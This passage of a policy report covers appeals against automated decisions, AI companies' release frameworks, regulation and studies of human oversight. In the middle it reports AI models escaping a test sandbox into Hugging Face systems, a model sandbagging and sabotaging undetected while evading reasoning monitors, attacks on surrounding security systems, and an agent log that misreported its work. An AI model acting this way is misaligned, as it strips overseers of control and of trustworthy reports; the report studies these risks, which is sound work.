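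Successful appeals can also come too late. Under US federal standards, states should decide 60% of first-level unemployment appeals within 30 days, which is fast enough to prevent many evictions. Social Security disability hearings took nearly a year on average in 2024. The US Government Accountability Office counted about 110,000 people who died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on a disability appeal. No ruling could restore the income those people had lacked, though the office didn't find that waiting caused the deaths.

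An appeal protects people much better if it comes before the decision takes effect. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cuts off welfare payments, because someone wrongly deprived of them may have nothing to live on while waiting for a later hearing. However, the state then keeps paying some people who aren't entitled to the money and may never recover it. The approach also does less for new applicants, who have no existing payments to continue.

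### The case for automation

Supporters of automation compare it with the offices it would replace, where decisions are slow and vary with the person making them. The economists Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand estimated in 2013 that for about 23% of applicants for US disability insurance, the outcome depended on which examiner handled the claim. In Michigan, judges changed 41% of the agency's decisions in the cases they heard in the year to September 2016, a figure that isn't limited to MiDAS. The ICO says automation could bring faster outcomes and more consistent application of the rules. The US personnel office says avoiding AI may be lowering the "efficiency and quality" of federal hiring.

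A consistent error is also easier to trace. If an office records the inputs and software version behind each decision, staff can correct the fault, re-run every case and find the people affected, including those who never complained. They can't re-run a caseworker's judgment from three years ago. Australia could identify the debts based on averaging and refund people without asking each one to prove a loss. The Dutch authority had to reassess files one by one because officials had decided them individually, and many parents waited years.

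The ability to re-run cases helps agencies repair errors, but only once someone decides to look for them. Michigan and Australia searched their records after lawsuits and political pressure, and until then, being able to re-run cases did not help the people they were still pursuing.

A routine check would have taken little work. If Michigan's staff had picked ten computer-only findings at random in the first month and decided them again by hand, they would have expected to reverse eight or nine. M-25-21 comes closest to requiring such a check, calling for periodic human review "where feasible". Colorado's law and Article 22 largely leave it to the person who was refused to discover the error.

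## Deciding whether to release a general-purpose model

An agency can test a benefits system on settled cases because it knows what kind of decision the system will make. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such set of cases, because customers may use the model to draft refusal letters, tutor children or look for security flaws, and many of these uses begin only after release. The leading AI companies therefore base the release decision mainly on what a model can do, concentrating on a few abilities that could help cause a catastrophe.

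### The common form of company frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) use different terms but follow a similar sequence. The company describes a dangerous ability and sets a capability threshold, the level at which that ability would seriously raise the risk. It then tests new models for signs that they have reached the threshold. If a model has, the company needs stronger safeguards, and senior staff decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

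In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for cyberattacks if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target by itself. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating also requires them during development. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get it to do. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because better tools may later enable the same model to do more.

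| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 | 3, September 2025 |
| Main dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, AI that evades control |
| Effect of reaching a threshold | Safeguards before release or during development | Planned safeguards and a published risk analysis | A safety case before general release |
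| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | An internal governance body |

None of the three frameworks gives an outsider a veto. At OpenAI, a committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a model could automate AI research and the company has removed important details from its public risk report, but the reviewers can only comment. The staff who do the testing can also change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, a claim the company disputes.

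The standard for safeguards is also loose. OpenAI requires that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's text sets no level of assurance, so it isn't much of a commitment. But a numerical standard would be hard to apply, because nobody has good data on how often a model would help cause a catastrophe.

Even the thresholds are hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to comply with new laws, reports that OpenAI has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it couldn't rule that out. Canada does the reverse, telling departments to choose the lowest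 score on its questionnaire when they don't know an answer.

### Why the domain of use has little effect

The biology and computer security thresholds concern harm that could arise in those fields, not the industries customers work in. A single release decision can make the same model available to a hospital and a games studio. A model too weak to help with a weapon or a major cyberattack can pass OpenAI's tests even if many agencies intend to use it to refuse benefits. Sector regulators and OpenAI's own usage policies have to cover those uses.

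Anthropic's sabotage threshold is a partial exception, because it depends on use as well as ability. It applies when people rely heavily on an AI system with extensive access to sensitive assets, and the system could plausibly commit sabotage that "irreversibly" and substantially raises the chance of a later global catastrophe. For now, Anthropic expects this to apply mostly inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successor or with evidence about its safety.

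The same policy recommends that developers show that their models can't carry out "irreversible (which would generally mean unnoticed) sabotage". The words in brackets link reversibility to detection, which most rules treat separately. A company that discovers tampering the next day can discard the damaged model and train it again. If it discovers the tampering two years later, it may have built several more models with the damaged one's help, and repair could mean discarding them all.

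### OpenAI's five criteria

Reversibility matters in a different way at OpenAI, where it helps to determine which dangers the company tests for at all. OpenAI makes an ability a "tracked category" only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
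- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms at once, or those harms are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

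OpenAI based these partly on a framework from Meta. The last criterion contains an "or", so it excludes only one of four possible combinations.

| | Someone could feasibly remedy the harm | Nobody could feasibly remedy the harm |
|---|---|---|
| People feel the harm at once | Meets the criterion | Meets the criterion |
| The harm builds up slowly | Fails the criterion | Meets the criterion |

A cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity would meet the criterion even if engineers could restore power within a week. Wrong decisions that slowly deprive people of money would not meet it, because a government could in principle pay the money back.

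There is a sensible reason for leaving out harms that are both slow and remediable: they give people time to respond, and a company that held back every model until it had dealt with them might never release anything. But under this criterion, a harm counts as remediable if a remedy is feasible, even if nobody would notice the harm in time to apply it. Australia refunded the money it took under Robodebt, but only after more than four years, when a refund could no longer undo much of the harm.

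The criterion also treats speed differently from most of the rules covered so far. In benefits decisions, the danger is that errors take years to surface. OpenAI's definition gives a harm no extra weight for staying hidden that long, but gives it more weight if people feel it at once, presumably because the company would have no time to withdraw the model first.

The other criteria exclude slow harms too. Robodebt's unlawful debts came to less than a hundredth of the damage that OpenAI calls severe. Gradual effects, such as dependence on AI advice or loss of trust in the news, might be irremediable and so meet the fifth criterion. But they would probably fail the second, because a pre-release test can't show how ten years of use will change a society.

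The criteria affect which risks OpenAI tracks. The first version of its framework tracked a model's ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI dropped this in the April 2025 version, stating that persuasion risks don't fit the criteria and that many of them need a response from society as a whole. The framework doesn't specify which criterion they fail. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that even if society needs to respond, OpenAI must still do its part. Google DeepMind, however, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

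OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers manipulation, but calls its approach exploratory and sets no tiers for this risk. OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for a coordinated propaganda campaign, which leaves traces in many accounts, but less plausible for a model that nudges millions of users slightly in one direction, since no single conversation would look wrong.

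The fifth criterion applies only when deciding whether a category goes on the list. After that, the decision about a particular model depends on its abilities and safeguards, and nobody has to reassess how far the harm from that release could be undone.

The April 2025 criteria still appear to be in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It announced a revision in August but kept using the existing thresholds, and it does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

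### The first model rated Critical

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In 2026, a model called Astra tested both the requirement and the expectation.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
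|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability; paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and a continuing hold on its largest planned run; promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
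| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra to the public |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave the first notice, only 27 days before the release. In between, OpenAI let work continue where stricter controls were in place instead of halting all development, and it formally rated the model Critical only when it was ready to declare the safeguards adequate. The company can therefore argue that it never had a Critical model without suitable safeguards. But this also means that the halt rule did little to constrain OpenAI, because the company chose when the rule took effect.

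OpenAI had substantial reasons for its decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Another test gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, the predecessor tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

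OpenAI also sped up its detection of problems. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor that examines a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. In the most serious cases, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

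Before this change, OpenAI chose which work to monitor by how dangerous it expected that work to be. This approach failed in July 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that during a cybersecurity test, the company's models broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even a test, then, can do harm outside the laboratory. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model involved because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. A gate based on capability depends on judging that capability correctly, and here the misjudgment also left the model without the monitoring that could have revealed the error.

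Monitoring Astra has limits too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the model is better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. These findings come largely from tests with such instructions, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall. OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously and is still investigating it, but the company was releasing a model that could do more damage than its predecessor and was better able to hide it.

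In response, OpenAI wants to move part of the gate earlier. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI regards a full safety case, of the kind used in aviation, as a goal it cannot yet meet.

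### Speed and reversal in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers a broader range of risks. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

A "systemic risk" under the code must be specific to the most advanced abilities, have a significant effect on the EU, and be able to spread widely. The code lists six features that contribute to such a risk. One is high velocity, meaning the harm could develop faster than people can respond, and another is that the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse. The others concern growing capability, wide reach, chain reactions, and whether a few people could cause disproportionate damage.

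OpenAI requires a risk to meet all of its criteria, whereas the code treats speed and irreversibility as features that strengthen the case for including a risk. A slow, reparable harm can therefore still qualify under the code. Signatories also have to consider risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, which can bring in slow, diffuse harms in a way that OpenAI's framework does not.

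Reversibility has limited influence on the release decision. The code requires every signatory to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, regardless of reversibility. Companies then decide whether each risk is acceptable using tiers that they define mainly by capability. Reversibility can help add another risk to the list, but the code doesn't require stronger safeguards for a harm just because it can't be undone, or treat a harm as more serious because it takes longer to discover.

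### Forms of release, from most to least reversible

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a company's options for releasing a model as a range from fully closed to fully open. These options differ greatly in how far the company can later reverse its decision.

| Form of release | How the company can stop further use | What it can't take back | How it learns of misuse |
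|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Shut the model down | Damage to outside systems; flaws the model put into code or later models | Its own logs and staff |
| Vetted customers | End a contract or close an account | Results already delivered | Logs tied to known organisations |
| Public access through the company's servers | Change or switch off the model for everyone | Results already delivered; rival models trained on them | Automated monitoring, with less knowledge of who the users are |
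| Open weights | It can't | The model itself | Mostly from outsiders |

A model can cause harm in internal use even if its developer can shut it down. Staff may give an internal model wider access and fewer restrictions than any customer would get, and the Hugging Face breach happened before any release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, accordingly sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external release.

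The first three forms are also reversible only while the company controls the weights. If a thief copies them, a restricted release becomes close to an open one, except that the public doesn't know about it. This is one reason the frameworks set higher computer security standards for more capable models.

A company that releases a model's weights loses control of the model and can't see what users ask it, so it may never learn of misuse that monitoring on its own servers would have caught. A company can move down the table at any time, but it can't move back up once it has reached the last row, open weights.

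Under OpenAI's framework, publishing the weights of an existing model can require a new review, in which testers should account for the possibility that outsiders will retrain it. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back".

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the main test. OpenAI's researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and it still fell short of the High threshold. The company published the weights in August. Irreversibility led to a delay and a harder test here, a greater effect than it has under most sector-specific rules.

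There are some good arguments for open weights. Outside researchers can study the model directly, a clinic can run it without sending patient records to anyone, and no company can withdraw it from people who depend on it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) found that most research hadn't shown how much risk open models added beyond existing tools such as web search. That criticism was fair at the time, but it is weaker for a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, because a web search can't do that.

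Restricting access may only delay the spread of a model's capabilities. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", in which defenders have a possibly temporary advantage before offensive cyber abilities become widely available. If other developers will publish a comparable model within a year, holding back the weights gives software makers up to a year to fix flaws. The number of flaws they fix determines whether the restriction was worthwhile.

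### One model for two groups of users

A company can also give different people different versions of the same model. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

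The gate here depends on the type of user rather than on the model's abilities. This makes sense for knowledge that helps both attackers and defenders, since a criminal and a hospital's security team may ask the same question about a flaw. A model can't easily tell them apart from the question, but a company can check who applicants are before granting access, and then knows whom to cut off if one misuses the model.

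Ending a customer's access stops further use but doesn't retrieve an exploit the customer has already copied, so most of the protection has to come from the check before access is granted. Offering Fable and Mythos separately protects the public only as well as Fable's safeguards hold up, because both use the same underlying model and someone who got past those safeguards might obtain much of what Mythos offers without applying.

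OpenAI made a similar choice with Astra, releasing the model broadly but limiting the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with plans to give more defenders access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the company admitted the limit would also block some legitimate defensive work. This is likely to affect small organisations and individuals most, such as a volunteer who maintains widely used software and has no security department to apply for access.

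### When a company will delay

Companies promised more in the early frameworks than in the current ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023, says one goal was to create "forcing functions". If a company's policy declared it unsafe to train a model without certain protections, staff would have to build them urgently or stop. Anthropic's earlier policy accordingly committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

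Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't. Anthropic cites a collective action problem: if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, it loses its influence and they set the pace.

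The current policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

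The case between these is a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic's policy promises no delay in that case, although it led the company to rewrite the policy. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, its board and an independent trust must approve the risk report. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must publicly acknowledge doing so, remain more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully.

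GovAI, an AI governance research centre, argues in its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company wouldn't keep. It worries that other companies will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report.

The policy leaves Anthropic free to delay in other circumstances. On 30 November 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three measures:

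- Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, the work of making AI behave as intended. Smaller-scale research continues.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

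Anthropic's stated aim in delaying training by six weeks was to enter the next training run with better protection. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That would give society very little extra time, but the estimate doesn't measure whether six weeks will be enough to improve protection.

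The release pause lasts until Anthropic decides the filters have improved, while the 14-day wait ends on schedule regardless of what anyone has found. The wait gives staff time to study a model before it helps build the next one, when removing it is still easy. Two weeks of testing might well reveal a tendency to cheat on programming tasks, but it might miss sabotage that a model carefully hid, which Anthropic's own policy treats as irreversible.

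### A shared limit on capability

If competition puts a company that waits alone at a disadvantage, companies could agree to wait together. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The proposal resembles the adaptive speed limit described earlier, but it restricts how capable a model is rather than how many people use it.

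Such an agreement needs a measure that everyone accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

exp[−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ]

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2. Lower is better. The measure is cheap to compute, and it doesn't depend on someone inventing a new examination each time models master the last one.

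Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. He also warned that the limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could then comply with the limit while its models became more dangerous.

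A 2022 result supports Kaplan's first point. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predicted text worse than even quite small models of the time, which were far worse than people at most useful work. Beating people on this measure is therefore weak evidence of general ability. A limit might combine several measures, but a combination would be harder to agree on, and each company would have a reason to favour the mix that made its own models look least advanced.

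### What the law adds

Companies can change their frameworks whenever they like, so legislators have tried to make some of their promises binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Act does not require an official to approve a model and gives the state no power to block one.

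A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic both comply with the law through documents separate from their better-known frameworks. OpenAI says its voluntary framework includes practices that go beyond the law, and a state would find those practices hardest to enforce.

SB 53's definition of catastrophe also excludes slow harm. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the single-incident requirement would probably exclude a model that caused $2 billion of damage through a million separate bad decisions.

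New York's RAISE Act begins to apply on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments negotiated with the governor removed that prohibition and brought the Act close to California's. It sets up a state office to oversee developers and allows fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations. (Both states also require companies to report serious safety incidents.)

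The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further by making developers of the most advanced systems take part in a federal testing programme. A developer that refused couldn't deploy its system, and the government wouldn't have to prove that the system was dangerous. Developers that took part could still release a system that tested badly, unless Congress later adopted stricter rules.

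Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Safety advocates criticised the draft as weaker than legislation already before Congress.

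Requiring the government to convince a court protects developers from mistaken or politically motivated officials. But "imminent" is a hard standard to meet before release. If tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the government would have good evidence of the ability but perhaps none that anybody was about to use it. There must also be an imminent hazard for California's DMV to restrict driverless cars immediately, but the DMV can act before it finishes its investigation and without persuading a judge first.

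Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can call on a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

| Rule | Can the government block a release? | What must it show? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | No | Not applicable; it can fine violations |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | No | Not applicable; it can fine violations |
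| Risk Evaluation Act, as introduced | Yes, if the developer doesn't take part in testing | Failure to take part, not danger |
| Anthropic's draft, as published by Politico | Yes, through a court | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act | Yes, by restriction, withdrawal or recall | That the measure is necessary and appropriate |

These standards are the same however a model is released. The European Commission can order the recall of a model that runs on a company's servers and expect the order to work. For an open-weight model, the same order would bind the developer but would not remove copies that others had already downloaded, so the Commission would have to act before publication. But the Code of Practice allows a developer to submit its safety report as late as the day of release.

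## Human oversight of decisions and of agents' actions

Some errors get past every pre-launch check, whether a regulator authorised the system or its developer chose to release it. Most rules therefore also rely on a person to catch errors while the system is running. This works only if that person can recognise an error and has the time and authority to act on it.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, puts the duty mainly on the provider, which must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to:

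- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output (automation bias)
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

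The provider can build human oversight measures into the system or specify steps for the deployer to take. Another article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

As an extra safeguard, a deployer of remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd, can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% would get past both. The actual figure would be higher because both people look at the same blurred image. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

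Article 14 requires the power to reverse an output, but it sets no deadline for detecting errors. An official with the power to cancel a mistaken refusal might discover the mistake the same afternoon or three years later. The required power also doesn't vary with how reversible the outcome is. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and a provider could treat irreversible harm as a greater risk, but the article doesn't require this. A system that ranks emergency calls could therefore have the same override button as one that scores loan applications.

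The duty on automation bias is also hard to enforce, because it concerns overseers' awareness rather than how many errors they catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily address such requirements. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but finding out whether overseers would press it at the right moment takes an experiment with people, and Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch.

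### Before, during or after the act

A person can approve an output before it takes effect, as Canada requires for its two highest impact levels and Utah requires for the first 250 patients in its prescription pilot. This prevents harm only if the reviewer can see the error then. A doctor can see that a dose is ten times too high, but can't foresee that the patient will react badly to the correct dose six months later.

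Alternatively, the system can act while a person watches, ready to step in. This works only if the error becomes visible before the harm is done and the person is paying attention. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), an analysis of human oversight published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. It also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called this kind of monitoring an "impossible task". Operators have to check that the automation is working well, even though engineers installed it because it does the job better than they do.

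Reviewing decisions and actions afterward takes the least staff effort, since staff can check a sample at their own pace. But the EDPS warns that the harm may already have happened by then, and that errors in cases outside the sample may never be corrected.

The best choice depends on both time to surface and reversibility.

| | Errors surface quickly | Errors surface slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Effects are reversible** | Review afterwards | Review afterwards, with records that let staff find and repair old cases |
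| **Effects are irreversible** | Approval beforehand if the error is visible then; otherwise a chance to intervene | No form of case-by-case oversight is enough |

Human oversight is hardest when errors are difficult to spot in individual decisions and difficult to reverse. Suppose a recruitment system slightly disfavours older applicants. Each rejection looks reasonable, so a manager who reviews them one at a time has no reason to object, and by the time anyone sees the pattern, other people have the jobs. Testing the system on many past applications would reveal more than individual approvals, and capping the number of employers that use it would limit the harm in the meantime.

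### How many errors overseers catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no data of their own to lose, so developers working on real projects might be more careful. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that reduces manual approval.

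Experts are less likely than novices to follow an AI system's wrong suggestions, but they still often do. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, a wrong suggestion cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Those who went wrong could mostly have rated the image correctly by themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, reports a similar pattern in a simulation with 223 health professionals, who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI at all.

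Discrimination is harder to spot than a misread scan because a single decision rarely reveals it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. The participants didn't follow the advice blindly, but they followed it in 55% of cases whether the AI was fair or biased. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the same study, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, and their choices mirrored the bias in simulated AI recommendations.

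Showing overseers more information has had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants could read every step the agent took. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. Only one of nine attempts to order a pizza failed. In that attempt, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three added items when the basket contained only two.

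The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Participants often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but the results suggest that an oversight tool shouldn't be judged by how confident its users feel.

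People aren't always worse than software at catching errors. The Parliament Magazine cites child welfare staff who corrected bad advice from an algorithm, perhaps because they had information about the families that the software lacked. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a lead AI agent and several specialised ones. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialised agents' errors, while the agents caught many of one another's errors and some of the person's, such as a wrong data folder. These figures cover only errors that somebody corrected, so the true catch rates were probably lower.

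*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments in this field use artificial checking tasks and research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning. So the exact percentages may not apply to a benefits office or a hospital. Still, these results give no reason to assume that a reviewer will catch most errors.

### The cost of checking every decision

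Suppose a benefits office makes 5,000 automated decisions a day and wants a person to spend two minutes checking each one. A reviewer who works eight hours without a break can check 240 decisions, so the office needs 21 reviewers. If 2% of the decisions are wrong, reviewers who catch half of the 100 daily errors let 50 through. At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's study, they would let through about 86.

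Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. If they do so in 1% of the 4,900 correct cases, they add 49 errors. Paying 21 salaries then reduces the daily total only from 100 errors to 99.

More time per case might help, but ten minutes for every decision would take 105 reviewers. The office could instead concentrate its 21 reviewers on doubtful cases. Suppose the software flags 1,000 decisions that contain 80 of the 100 errors. The reviewers can then spend ten minutes on each flagged decision. If they catch three-quarters of the errors they see, 40 errors get through instead of 50. But nobody looks at the other 4,000 decisions, which contain the remaining 20 errors, so the office would need to check a random sample of those as well.

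How well a system flags its own doubtful cases can matter as much as how often it is right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For an office with 5,000 decisions a day, that difference would mean 480 more reviews a day, or two more full-time reviewers.

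The example also assumes that reviewers stay equally alert all day. Each would see about five errors among 240 decisions, far fewer than the radiologists saw, and EDPS warns that vigilance declines when errors are rare. Reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of errors when the system is more accurate, although fewer errors might still get through overall.

### Whether oversight can excuse a flawed system

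In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, reviews 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. He says that requiring oversight anyway makes flawed systems look acceptable, because everyone assumes somebody will catch the mistakes, and shifts blame from the agency and its supplier to the employee who signed off. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the system.

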